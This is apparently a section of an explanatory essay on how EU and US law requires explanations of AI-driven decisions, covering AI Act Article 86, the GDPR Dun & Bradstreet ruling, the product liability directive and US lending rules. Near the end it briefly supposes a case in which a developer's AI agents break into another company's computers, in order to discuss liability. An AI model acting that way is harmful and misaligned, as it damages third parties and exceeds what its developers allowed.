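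Article 86 will be narrow even when it clearly applies. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 86*, limits the right to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also applies only where no other EU law already provides it. Patients will not have this right for an ordinary diagnostic device, because Annex III leaves out most medical products, though it lists emergency triage systems.

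Article 86 does not require an explanation of the model's whole calculation. A bank might comply by telling an applicant that a system scored her as high-risk mainly because of her debts, and that a loan officer then relied on the score. But if the bank bought the system, it may not know that debts were the main reason. Only the bank has a duty to explain the decision, so it needs a contract that obliges the supplier to provide this information.

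### Whether current explanation methods are good enough

Eight European experts doubted that companies could use today's explanation tools to meet the AI Act. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, approached 50 people and interviewed the eight who agreed, between December 2024 and March 2025. The eight included two researchers in explainable AI, several consultants, the head of an AI training company and an account executive at a software company.

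One called tools like SHAP "too technical for most end-users". Others complained that the Act does not specify what counts as transparent, and that few companies employ anyone who can use the tools properly. They worried that companies would respond to vague rules with superficial explanations written only to show compliance. They suggested separate rules for each sector, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a system under a regulator's supervision.

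When Nahar and colleagues gave students a written policy, many claimed to have followed requirements they had clearly missed, which fits the worry about box-ticking. The experts' other main complaint, that interpretability greatly reduces accuracy, is too general. One called this "a fundamental trade-off", but the loss is tiny on many tabular datasets, including the credit data most relevant to Annex III.

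The interview guide may also have made the Act seem more demanding than it is. It described Article 13 as requiring outputs that are "explainable to relevant stakeholders", but the article requires only that deployers can interpret an output and use it appropriately. A tool that fails the guide's version might still comply with the law. The study interviewed only eight volunteers, so it can show what worries people who work with the Act, but not whether a regulator would accept a particular SHAP chart. Regulators haven't had to decide that because the duties don't apply yet.

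### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. If a company makes a fully automated decision that seriously affects someone, that person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court interpreted that phrase in February 2025.

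The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court papers as CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. When she asked how the agency had reached its result, it said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed trade secret protection for the rest.

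An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. CK sued again, and the next court asked an expert what the agency had to hand over. As the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records, the expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data the agency had used;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
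- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether its account was true.

This list would suit an additive model. Boosted trees have no fixed value for each factor, because the effect of a person's age can depend on her address and income. An agency that used them could hand over the formula, but it would consist of thousands of small trees, and CK would understand no more than before.

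According to Data Protection Hub, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because few people could understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which a company can produce even for a black box.

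The explanation must also be true. In a passage quoted in BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the Court required an account of how the agency had obtained the result of the "actual" profiling. This seems to require what computer scientists call a faithful explanation, rather than a merely plausible one. A company that gives customers reasons written by a language model, without checking them against the scoring system, would probably not meet this requirement.

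A company can no longer withhold information simply by claiming a trade secret. Austrian law had normally denied people access to their data where it would reveal a business secret, but the Court held that national law can't impose such a blanket exclusion. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that a company claiming secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner who found a mistake on his COMPAS form, had no such procedure for finding out how much the mistake mattered.

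The ruling has less force where a person makes the final decision, because the GDPR right covers only decisions "based solely" on automated processing. But companies can't avoid it just by having an employee sign off on the system's output. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. Developers that run a scoring service can therefore owe people explanations directly, while those that only sell software usually don't, because they don't control the personal data.

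Article 86 of the AI Act could matter most for decisions that a person makes with help from an AI system. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, the article's effect may be limited because the GDPR already provides a similar right. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, wants regulators to apply the Court's reasoning to Article 86, so that people learn enough from an explanation to recognise a violation and complain about it. This standard would be hard to meet, because a true explanation of one refusal usually can't reveal discrimination.

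### Who pays when nobody can show what went wrong

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) also makes manufacturers liable when a defective product injures someone, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026. Free open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any business.

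The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover the refusal of a loan or job, so it adds nothing to the legal risk of an opaque credit model. It matters much more to developers of medical software.

An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. With a black box, the first and last of these can be nearly impossible to prove. The directive helps in several steps:

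1. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
2. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties because the technology is complex, but shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes whatever the claimant couldn't prove.
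4. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

Claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works to show that they face such difficulties, as DataGuidance notes from the directive's introduction.

Suppose a hospital had bought the pneumonia network under these rules, and an asthmatic patient had died after it rated him low-risk. His family could hardly find the fault among 600 weights, but their expert could run the network on the same patient records with and without asthma and show that asthma lowered the predicted risk. A court might then presume the defect, and the supplier would have to explain why the rating was sound.

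The supplier could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge at the time. Showing that its own team couldn't interpret the network would not be enough. Published research shows that a simpler model fitted to the same data reveals the asthma pattern, so a court would probably conclude that the defect was discoverable. The supplier would owe the family just as much even though the doctor also made a mistake, and it could not avoid liability through a clause in its contract with the hospital.

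These rules probably make opacity more expensive for developers whose systems can injure people. Suppose ten patients bring plausible claims of €200,000 each against the supplier of an opaque AI system. If three could prove the defect without the presumption, the supplier would pay €600,000. If the presumption helped four more and the supplier rebutted it in one of those cases, six would win and the supplier would pay €1.2 million.

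A readable model might not save the supplier that money. If the fault lay in one of the curves, the family's lawyer could point to it. But the developers could also have noticed it before anyone died, and if the model had handled the patient's case correctly, they could show that to the court. Developers of sound readable models gain the most from these rules. A developer of a black box must rely on test results, which can show that the system is usually right but may not show that it was right about this patient.

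Under the directive, courts cannot find a product defective only because a better one exists. A claimant would therefore have to show more than that the developer chose a black box when an interpretable model was available.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, but it doesn't have to describe how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how much longer the applicant would need to have lived at her address.

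The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to find the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just qualified, or furthest below the average of all applicants. This is the same as choosing a reference group in SHAP. A lender may use either, so two lenders with identical models could lawfully give the same person different reasons.

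SHAP can give different results from one run to the next, which is harder to reconcile with the rule. If the reasons in a lender's letter depend on which run it used, the lender would struggle to show that they were the main ones.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, took the view that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to check that those explanations are accurate, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. In 2023 it added that lenders can't choose the closest reason on its sample form if the real reason was something else.

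The bureau has since cut back on issuing guidance, and it withdrew 67 documents in May 2025. Lenders should check the status of the 2022 and 2023 documents before citing them. The duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it applies even if both documents have been withdrawn. Applicants can sue lenders that break it.

Colorado tried to regulate AI beyond lending. The AI law its governor signed in 2024 required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination and to document the systems' limits for deployers. It also required deployers to give people the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. Legislators later delayed the law from February to June 2026 amid disputes over a rewrite, so the 2024 text may no longer describe what developers have to do.

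States can also sue under more general laws. Suppose a developer's AI agents broke into another company's computers, and a state sued the developer, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If a court accepted this argument, the state probably wouldn't need to show why any particular agent took part, only that the developer could have expected such harm. The developer would then gain little by claiming that nobody can explain its model's behaviour.

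### What a team with a black box needs

The two project managers who told Evite and colleagues that European authorities do not allow black boxes in banks' decisions were wrong if they meant the AI Act or the GDPR. They may have been right about their own supervisor, who can refuse to approve a model that it can't examine. Each of the laws demands something different from a team that keeps its black box:

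| Law | What the team needs |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Tested accuracy, instructions that describe the system's limits, and a design that lets people overrule it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A way for the deployer to tell people what part the system played and what the decision rested on |
| GDPR | A true and understandable account of which personal data the system used and how |
| Product liability directive | Evidence strong enough to rebut a presumption that the system was defective |
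| US lending law | The specific main reasons for each refusal |

The American lending rule comes closest to a ban, because a lender that can't identify its reasons can't lawfully send the letter. In practice, a team can usually extract some reasons from any model, but it must then show that they are the right ones. This requires repeated runs, checks against the model and a saved copy of the exact version that made the decision. On credit data like GiveMeSomeCredit, a lender would do all that work for a tiny gain in accuracy, so the law gives it a good reason to choose the readable model.

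A hospital supplier faces different incentives. If its black box finds more cancers than any readable model, the AI Act lets the supplier sell it with good test results and honest instructions, and Article 86 will give most patients no right to an explanation. The product liability directive makes the supplier pay more often when the system injures someone, but a readable model that missed more cancers would injure people too.
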